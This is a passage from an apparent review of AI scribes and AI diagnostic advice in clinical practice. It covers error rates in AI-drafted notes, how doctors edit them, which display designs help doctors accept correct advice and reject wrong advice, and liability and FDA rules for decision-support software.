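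Six weeks later the woman is still coughing and sees a different doctor, who reads that lisinopril caused the cough. A cough from this kind of drug can take up to three months to clear, so the second doctor tells her to wait. But she has asthma, and she goes without an inhaler for another two months. If the first doctor had added "possibly" to the draft, the second would have known that the cause was still uncertain.

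### How many drafts contain errors?

Some of the best figures from real visits come from a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found an accidental omission in 18% and invented content (hallucination) in 11.5%. Another 9.3% misreported something from the visit or attributed it to the wrong person.

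The physicians found errors in 19 drafts (5.3%) that they rated as a potentially serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. One draft, for example, included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The physicians were volunteers rating drafts of their own visits, usually on the same day, and they could report only the errors they noticed.

For their August 2026 preprint, Fox and colleagues put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to compare the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. One model looked for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many clinics would have supplied details such as the patient's name. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure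 to 24.8%.

Clinicians who checked samples agreed with 32 of the 33 errors that the panel of models had confirmed. But they also accepted all 13 of the suspected errors they saw that the panel had rejected, so either the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags. When Fox and colleagues replaced the panel's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A scribe's error rate therefore means little unless we know what the reviewers counted as an error.

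Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven scribes on eight simulated UK consultations and had four doctors rate how serious each error was.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type rated serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Omissions were less likely to be serious than other errors, but they were so common that they made up 60% of serious errors. A doctor who checks a draft only for false statements would miss these omissions.

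Doctors' own notes contain errors too, and it's unclear whether AI drafts are worse. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes. According to NEJM Clinician, the study used five simulated visits and 11 scribes, and some recordings had accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks. The Hospitalist reports that in a back pain case, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes' notes averaged 20.3.

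Yet *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, found that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them. Unreliable ratings may explain part of the disagreement. Fox and colleagues cite a study that used a common quality scale to rate the same emergency department notes twice. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

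### What doctors change

Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 AI-drafted notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average, and one changed 69%. Physicians also rated a separate set of drafts and gave 68% a perfect score. Since they edited 85% of the 960 notes, many of their edits were probably matters of style or added detail.

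Other edits correct the substance. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 passages that Irvine clinicians had edited in 200 notes. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses; some passages fell into more than one category. Only 4% changed how certain a statement sounded. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians made this kind of change, they tended to add doubt. Doctors evidently notice some overconfident statements, but these studies didn't count the ones they left in.

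Many edits add facts that weren't in the AI's inputs. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and next steps in 30,000 US encounters. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, clinicians added information that the AI's inputs didn't support. A doctor might remember a finding nobody mentioned aloud, or have spoken to a colleague. This makes edit rates harder to interpret, because a heavily edited draft may have been an accurate account of the conversation. All the authors have ties to Abridge, which makes AI scribes.

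Doctors also differ in how much they say they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 UK GPs who used scribes. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation, and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. Almost half (44%) found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. If the GPs who correct the least receive drafts as flawed as everyone else's, some of them are probably signing notes that contain errors. About half the GPs considered the errors insignificant or minor.

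### How many errors survive the signature?

None of these studies reports how many AI errors remained in the notes doctors signed. Counting them would require comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same visits. Taylor and colleagues counted errors that physicians had noticed, while Fox and colleagues examined drafts that no clinician had edited. The two figures can't be combined to estimate how many errors doctors miss, because the studies differed in their AI scribes, consultations and definitions of an error.

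Even a low rate of serious errors could matter. If 5% of drafts contained a serious error and doctors caught 80% of those errors, one signed note in 100 would still contain one. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would sign about one such note a week.

The best evidence on errors after editing comes from summaries of hospital stays, not consultations. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Each admission had a summary written by the patient's doctors and another written by an LLM from the notes in the patient record. Ten trainee doctors edited the summaries without knowing whether a doctor or the LLM had written them. They had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each summary.

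The trainees changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior doctors then made 200 comparisons of the edited versions. They judged that the doctor-written version had fewer false statements in 52 comparisons and the AI version had fewer in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight. The senior doctors also rated the AI versions as more complete.

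The lead author, William Small, warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. That may explain part of the result. But nobody counted the false statements before the trainees started editing, so the AI summaries may have contained more of them from the start. The tool used OpenAI models from 2023 and worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. A doctor checking an AI scribe's draft has just seen the patient, which should make some errors easier to catch.

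Editing doesn't always make a draft more accurate. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compared three kinds of note for 50 cases. Unedited AI drafts scored 4.45 for correctness, notes that doctors wrote with the AI's help scored 4.38, and notes written without AI scored 4.20. The AI-assisted notes were more concise than the drafts but slightly less complete, so doctors may have cut accurate details along with unnecessary text. The differences are small, and these too were hospital documents.

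### What trials of scribes have measured

A randomised trial could show whether AI scribes change doctors' decisions. Fox and colleagues describe one by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with ordinary practice and included 48,349 visits with a scribe. It measured physicians' experience and used a survey to collect reports of errors, but did not check the notes. Neither measure can show whether diagnosis or treatment got better or worse.

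Other research has also focused on doctors' work. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians spent modestly less time in the record and on documentation. The savings were largest among those who used a scribe in more than half of their visits. Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* said that editing and proofreading sometimes cancelled out the time saved.

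A trial that measures only time saved is a poor test of an AI scribe's safety because doctors can save time by checking drafts less or by signing them unread.

Scribes could also improve decisions, since a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that eye contact and listening improved immediately. A trial would have to assess diagnoses and treatments to find out whether this leads to better care.

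### Links from the note to its source

Some tools link each sentence of the note to the part of the transcript it came from. In the cough example, a doctor who clicked on "Cough due to lisinopril" would see the words "It might be the lisinopril" and could correct the note in seconds. NYU Langone added a similar feature to its hospital summaries after the study, linking each fact to the clinical note it came from.

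There is no good evidence yet that doctors open these links or that notes with links contain fewer errors. NYU Langone's published error comparison predates its links, but NYU Langone has planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time. A Stanford tool that writes hospital summaries also adds citations, and TechTarget reports that physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges. According to Stanford University (2026), feedback on 100 of the tool's summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. We can't tell from these figures whether the citations kept hallucinations rare.

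Links also don't help doctors find omissions, because missing information has no sentence to click on. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, 85% of ratings for citing sources were high, but 45% of ratings for thoroughness were negative. Omissions made up 23% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed and 54% to 86% of those in the earlier audits they reviewed.

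A link can also make a false statement look well supported, as some of CORA's citations did. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed to a wrist brace. Two scribes recorded the splint as applied. A link from that statement could take the doctor to the words about the splint but leave out the correction that followed.

### Can anyone check the note later?

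If the clinic deletes the recording and transcript, the second doctor in the cough example can't find out that the first one said "might". If the scribe's maker keeps them in its own system, the second doctor may not be able to open them. There is no settled practice for keeping these records. In their interview study, Guo and colleagues list retention among the open legal and ethical questions about scribes.

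Some organisations keep the drafts, which let researchers at Abridge and Irvine compare them with the finished notes. That comparison shows what the doctor changed. To find an error that the doctor missed, a reviewer also needs to know what people said during the consultation. A transcript helps but may contain errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six scribes for primary care, and none consistently produced an error-free transcript. Repeated and missing words could also slow a later review.

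Keeping every recording would create a privacy problem. Patients say things they may not want stored, and the microphone can pick up information about other people. In one visit at Irvine, a nurse came in with a message about another patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included it in the draft. A clinic could keep recordings for a few weeks, check a random sample against the signed notes and delete the rest. It could then estimate how many errors its doctors miss, but a doctor who questioned a note a year later would have nothing to check it against.

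### When the draft proposes a diagnosis or plan

An AI scribe that records only what the doctor decided is a documentation tool. If its draft includes a diagnosis or treatment the doctor never mentioned, that addition is in practice advice, however regulators classify the scribe.

AI scribes already add diagnoses and advice to notes by accident. Four of the seven scribes that Draper and colleagues tested added a diagnosis the clinician hadn't proposed. Each did so once, in a consultation about prostate symptoms, and the diagnosis was usually a benign enlarged prostate. None suggested a test. In the cardiology clinic, a draft said "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment, although that decision was outside the cardiologist's scope.

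Such advice may be harder to resist than an alert or a list of suggestions, which the doctor can recognise as coming from the software. Doctors expect a draft note to contain their own conclusions, so they have to notice that the advice isn't theirs before they can reject it. A doctor who was still undecided when the consultation ended might also accept a plausible diagnosis in the draft without further thought.

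The line between recording care and ordering it may become less clear as AI scribes do more. Some of the Irvine clinicians wanted tools that could read the patient record and draft the orders they mentioned during the visit. Access to the patient's medicine list could prevent some errors, such as confusing two drugs with similar names. But a misheard dose in a draft order could reach the pharmacy the same day, while the same mistake in a note might do no harm until another doctor relied on it.

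Researchers could use the recordings to measure how much these drafts influence doctors. A recording captures what the doctor said before the draft appeared, so it provides some evidence of the doctor's first opinion, which ordinary consultations lack. Researchers could count how often a diagnosis or treatment first appears in the draft and how often it remains in the signed note. That count could overstate the draft's influence, because the doctor may have already thought of the diagnosis or treatment without saying it aloud.

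## Which ways of displaying AI output improve doctors' decisions?

Clinics can rarely make an AI model more accurate, but they can often influence how its output appears in the patient record. The AI's diagnosis could appear before or after the doctor enters their own, alone or in a list, with or without an explanation or a coloured warning.

The best displays would help doctors accept more correct advice (a higher RAIR) and resist more wrong advice (a higher RSR). Some displays raise one and lower the other because they only make doctors more or less willing to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Few experiments comparing displays recorded what doctors thought before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR are unavailable for most of them. The next best evidence is how often doctors agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

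### Should the AI or the doctor go first?

Seeing AI advice first can alert doctors to a diagnosis they would have missed, but they may also anchor on it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the advice before and after doctors gave their own answers. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the tool along with the case, and then kept or revised them.

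The tool could also combine the doctor's and the AI's views in a table of possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether it came from the doctor, the AI or both, and gave a short critique of the evidence for and against it. This was meant to make doctors compare the two lines of reasoning before settling on an answer.

Physicians scored 75% on average with their usual reference sources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first opinion. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI-first group also took about a minute less per case, though that difference wasn't statistically clear.

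Anchoring could still be harmful. The AI was usually right and nobody planted errors, so physicians who anchored on its answers would usually have gained from it. In the doctor-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's answer and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues didn't report separate results for right and wrong advice, so their trial can't show which order produces better RAIR or RSR.

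The trial also can't show how much the synthesis helped, because both groups could see it. It appeared automatically for the doctor-first group and was optional for the other, so the groups differed in more than the order. Everett and colleagues credit their tool's design for the improvement, noting that an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4. However, 32% of that trial's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. A fair test would give similar doctors the same AI with and without the synthesis.

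### When the AI anchors on the doctor

A second opinion is most useful if it is independent. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases in which the physician answered first and 29 in which the AI did, to see whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of the physician-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. The AI seems to have moved towards the physician's answers, even though it was instructed to ignore them when forming its own. But the 3% is puzzling, because physicians in the AI-first group could read the AI's list before writing their own.

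Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, provide stronger evidence. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight AI models, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning, which included a list of possible diagnoses. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, partly because they could copy it. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often than they had alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop. The clinicians' reasoning was prepared text, so the study doesn't show how doctors would respond to the models.

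A doctor who asks such a model for a second opinion may get their own opinion back and take the agreement as confirmation. The Danish physicians made a similar mistake by counting a dipstick result twice.

Software can reduce this problem without taking up the doctor's time. For example, the record could send the AI the patient's history before the doctor enters a diagnosis, then hide the AI's answer until the doctor has entered one. The AI still wouldn't be fully independent, because old notes might contain a previous doctor's diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues also found that, in the three models they tested, telling the model the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading input while keeping the benefit of good input.

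They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the models repeated 5% of the clinicians' potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32%.

### Making the doctor commit to an answer

Some designs hide the AI's advice until the doctor has entered a provisional diagnosis. A doctor who has already thought the case through should be better at resisting wrong advice, but may also be slower to give up a wrong diagnosis of their own.

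The doctor-first group in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked this way and did worse than the AI-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is some evidence that the approach makes decisions worse, although the AI's tendency to copy the physician could also explain the result. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic decision support in which early suggestions improved accuracy, but suggestions made after doctors had formed their first hypotheses had little effect.

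Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that doctors will judge that advice well. The physicians using CORA and the dermatologists judging skin images all answered first, yet the physicians accepted some of the AI's mistakes and the dermatologists rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their own. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice before answering, so they don't show how much answering first affected RAIR or RSR.

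If a tool waits for the doctor to type a diagnosis before showing its output, as Penda's does, the extra work during a visit depends on when the doctor would normally type it. Doctors who already do so while the patient is in the room have nothing more to type, but those who write notes after the visit would have to stop and type something extra.

### Suggestions that appear while the patient is talking

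A tool can also update its suggestions throughout the conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested such a tool with 13 Spanish family physicians, who spoke to 260 computer-generated patients with difficult diagnoses. In 140 consultations, the screen showed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the physicians worked without the AI or any reference sources.

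Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the AI took 35 seconds longer on average, an increase of 11%.

The tool also produced suggestions in the consultations without AI but hid them. This shows how often physicians would have chosen the AI's diagnosis without seeing it.

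| | AI's suggestion hidden | AI's suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Showing the suggestions increased agreement by about 18 points when the AI was right and 17 points when it was wrong. Physicians seem to have followed the AI more without becoming more selective, which would raise RAIR and lower RSR. They still did better overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. The increase in agreement with wrong suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.09), so it is only a warning sign.

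The AI seemed to help most with hard cases. It raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. But the researchers defined difficulty by how well physicians in the same study had done without the AI. If those physicians did well on a case by chance, it was more likely to count as easy, and the AI would look worse by comparison. The reverse is true of hard cases, so some of the pattern is probably due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

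### Traffic lights and confidence scores

A warning could help doctors spend their limited checking time on the advice most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial of 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of them.

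Physicians assigned to the nudge saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the advice panel, as a general reminder that the AI makes mistakes. They also saw a percentage and a coloured light beside each piece of advice. The control group saw the same advice without these additions.

Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and their average rating set the colour of the light. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90% and the models' ratings were 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the light would be red.

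Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average covers all six cases, so it doesn't separate the nudge's effect on responses to right and wrong advice, or show whether both RAIR and RSR rose. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, the gain on the three cases with errors would be about 15 points. If it made physicians doubt right advice, the gain on those three cases would have to be larger.

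It's also unclear which part of the nudge worked, because the same physicians saw both the general accuracy figure and the lights. The lights may work less well on mistakes an AI makes on its own than on planted ones, because different models can share a misconception. In this trial, one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, had also produced the advice.

Errors would also be rarer in a clinic, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms. In a hypothetical example, the light turns red for 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 100 recommendations produce 45 red lights, 40 of them correct. If only 10% is wrong, they produce 17 red lights, 8 of them correct. Doctors may then start to ignore the lights, as many do with other alerts.

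Physicians can read a light almost instantly, but checking the advice after a red one might take minutes. The lights in this trial also appeared only when physicians opened the advice panel, so they couldn't help those who left it closed. Penda's clinicians often skipped advice they had to ask for, so Penda's tool now runs in the background.

A plain confidence score should work similarly, but only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor alone is right in 70. The AI labels 60 of its answers "high confidence", and 57 of those are right. It labels the other 40 "low confidence", and 23 of those are right. If the doctor follows the high-confidence answers and decides the other 40 cases alone, getting 28 right, the doctor gets 85 right in total, which is more than either would get alone.

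But cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for the doctor too. If the doctor gets only 20 of those 40 right, the total is 77, and copying the AI every time would have been better. A tool that showed "80% confident" beside every answer would be accurate on average but wouldn't help the doctor decide which answers to trust. AMIE's confidence was no more useful than that for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. None of these trials tested a confidence score without other cues, so its separate effect on doctors is unknown.

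### Do explanations help?

Explanations could let doctors check the AI's reasoning and find the flaw when the AI is wrong. The best-known test of this, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, had discouraging results. It studied an older, image-based kind of AI. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part, and about half of them saw explanations. The participants had to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

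Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard AI's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not offset this harm, which is good evidence that they didn't reliably help clinicians resist wrong advice. But LLM explanations are written in prose, which a doctor may find easier to check against the patient's history.

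Later imaging research also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase could be due to chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a more positive result, but it tested only correct advice, so it can't show whether explanations helped doctors judge the advice or just made them believe all of it.

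LLM explanations have produced more promising results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was right.

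| | Diagnosis only | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologist agreed when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologist agreed when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |

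Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was larger than chance would likely produce. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. Radiologists did follow wrong advice much less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning may have mainly helped them accept correct advice.

Some of the gain also came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes as the AI without its advice, but it's impossible to tell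 how many because they gave no answer before seeing it.

Reading 189 words takes about 50 seconds at ordinary speed, and reading 63 words takes about 17. The extra half-minute is more than a tenth of the average consultation at the Kenyan hospital. Showing a short reason, with the rest available on request, might suit a busy clinic better, though this experiment didn't test that.

Doctors may also feel more confident without being more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a tool that plotted a patient's risk over time and let them examine the factors behind it. With the tool, they reported less mental effort and more confidence, but they were about as accurate as without it. Senior clinicians examined the data more actively and took slightly longer.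 With so few participants, the study could have missed a real change in accuracy.

Citations can mislead doctors too, as some of CORA's seem to have done.

### How many options should the screen show?

Alerts often recommend a single alternative, which the doctor can only accept or reject. *Multiple suggested care alternatives and decision making* (Altinger, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 402 US primary care physicians that tested whether more alternatives would help. The trial tested the design of the patient record, not AI.

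RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) reports on physicians who read about a patient with hip arthritis whose current plan was a referral for surgery, and another with back pain whose plan was opioids. They could keep the plan or choose an alternative. When the record showed one alternative, 44% chose it, compared with 62% who chose an alternative when it showed two, three or four, with no further difference beyond two.

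The result contradicts an influential 1995 study, which found that extra options made decisions harder and led people to keep the existing plan. Collins, a co-author of the new trial, notes in *More options, more action* that the earlier work included neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery.

The share of physicians choosing an alternative did not increase when more than two were shown, which suggests that they weren't just picking at random from a longer list. If they had been, the share would have been 50% with one alternative, 67% with two, 75% with three and 80% with four.

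The trial shows that a second option can reduce under-use of good advice. But all the alternatives in the trial were appropriate, so it didn't test whether a second option helps physicians resist wrong advice. An AI's list may include wrong options, and adding more options could make decisions worse.

Lists of diagnoses also differ from lists of treatments, because several treatments can be reasonable but usually only one diagnosis explains the symptoms. When the AI's first choice was wrong, the radiologists who saw five diagnoses followed it much more often than those who saw only one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been easier to spot. A list could also be safer with a more accurate model. For treatments, two good alternatives seem enough,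 and they take less time to read than four.

### Comparing the features

None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. The costs in the table are partly estimates, because few experiments timed each feature separately.

| Feature | Effect on decisions | Accepting right and resisting wrong advice | Cost in a short visit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice first | No clear overall difference from doctor first; better diagnoses and next steps | Not measured separately | Little or none | Moderate for written cases; one trial with few wrong answers |
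| Doctor commits first | Worse diagnoses and next steps than AI first in one trial | Probably helps resist wrong advice but may reduce acceptance of right advice | A few seconds, if the doctor would type a diagnosis anyway | Weak |
| Synthesis of both views | Accuracy improved, but the synthesis may not be the reason | Not measured | Time to read a table | Weak; no comparison without it |
| AI answers before seeing the doctor's view | Should prevent the AI from copying the doctor's mistakes | Not tested with doctors | None | Good evidence that models copy; none on doctors' decisions |
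| Suggestions during the conversation | +12.3 points for including the right diagnosis | More agreement with right advice and possibly with wrong advice | About 35 seconds | Moderate for the gain; weak for the harm |
| Accuracy figure with a traffic light | +7.6 points for diagnostic reasoning | The overall score can't separate them | Almost none to look at; more to check a red light | Moderate; one preprint with planted errors |
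| Confidence score alone | Unknown | Could improve both if the score separates right answers from wrong ones | Almost none to read | Very weak |
| Explanations from image-based AI | Little or no added benefit | Did not offset a biased model | Some reading time | Fairly strong for older imaging AI |
| Step-by-step reasoning from an LLM | +12.2 points compared with no AI | Slightly more agreement with right advice; no clear gain in resisting wrong advice over a bare diagnosis | About half a minute more than a bare diagnosis | Moderate; one trial in radiology |
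| List of five diagnoses | No clear gain over no AI | Much more agreement with wrong advice | About 40 seconds more than a bare diagnosis | Moderate; one trial in radiology |
| Two or more good treatment alternatives | 62% chose an alternative, compared with 44% | More acceptance of good options; wrong options not tested | A few seconds | Good for record design; untested with AI |

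## How do legal responsibility and regulation affect the doctor's decision?

If a doctor follows wrong AI advice and a patient is harmed, the patient will usually bring a claim against the doctor or the doctor's employer. Courts generally ask whether the doctor took as much care as a reasonable doctor would have, and using software doesn't remove that duty. The doctor holds the licence, can examine the patient and can refuse the advice, while the software's maker never meets the patient and usually sells the tool to support someone else's decision.

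Worry about blame can push a doctor towards the AI or away from it. Suppose a tool warns that a breathless patient may have a blood clot in the lung, and the doctor thinks this is unlikely. If the doctor dismisses the alert and the patient dies of a clot, the patient record will show that a correct warning was on the screen. If the doctor orders a scan instead and it finds nothing, the patient probably won't sue.

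The incentive reverses when the AI recommends something unusual, such as a drug that few colleagues would prescribe. If the drug does harm, the doctor has to explain why they trusted a new tool over normal practice. Colleagues may not be sympathetic either, judging by the low ratings Johns Hopkins clinicians gave an imaginary physician who relied on AI.

Blame can shift the treatment threshold described earlier. Let M be the blame a doctor expects for missing a clot and F the blame for ordering a needless scan. A doctor who thought only about blame would order the scan when the chance of a clot was above F ÷ (M + F). Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 99 times F, which makes this threshold 1%, and that scanning benefits patients on average only when the chance is above 5%. The doctor would then practice what people call defensive medicine, scanning patients whose chance is between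 1% and 5% even though those scans are harmful on average.

### What mock jurors decided

Two experiments suggest that doctors have reason to fear overriding a correct AI. Both were about radiologists, who interpret scans, and neither involved a consultation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The versions differed in whether an AI had also read the scan and, if so, whether it had found the problem.

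Mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI had also missed it than when the AI had found it, according to Penn State. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% judged against the radiologist when the AI had found it. The same mistake therefore carried less legal risk when the radiologist agreed with the AI than when they disagreed with it.

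Mock jurors blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI made errors. The error figures included the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's positive findings that are wrong. For the invented clot detector in general practice, that rate was about 97%. Jurors who know only about the one alert that turned out to be right may struggle to understand why a doctor would dismiss it.

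The second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a 50-year-old's brain scan, which an AI had flagged as abnormal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). One group was told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and the other that the radiologist had read it twice.

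Nearly 75% of the first group and 53% of the second thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. If the groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 11 to 33 percentage points. The second reading made no difference to the patient, but jurors may have taken it as a sign of diligence.

A workflow that protects the doctor may not be best for patients. In a consultation, recording a diagnosis, looking at the AI's advice and then deciding again would be the nearest equivalent to reading a scan twice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who worked in that order did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's advice first.

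Reading a short case is very different from hearing lawyers and expert witnesses at a trial, and in many countries judges decide these claims without a jury. Neither experiment covered a doctor who gave a harmful treatment because an AI recommended it. Both measured how the public judges doctors, so they can't show how much fear of a lawsuit changes what doctors do.

### The US test for decision support

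The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has to decide which decision support software counts as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an ECG tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
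3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

A warning about the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin can meet all four criteria. Software that interprets an ECG fails the first, and software that gives its recommendations to patients fails the third.

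FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends ways for makers to meet the fourth condition. They should state which patients the tool is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify what is missing or unknown about the patient. Makers may use another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis of the advice.

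The FDA says automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because clinicians lack time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth condition. A doctor with four minutes per patient may have just as little time to check a suggestion, but the condition depends on the decision the software is intended for, regardless of how busy the clinic is.

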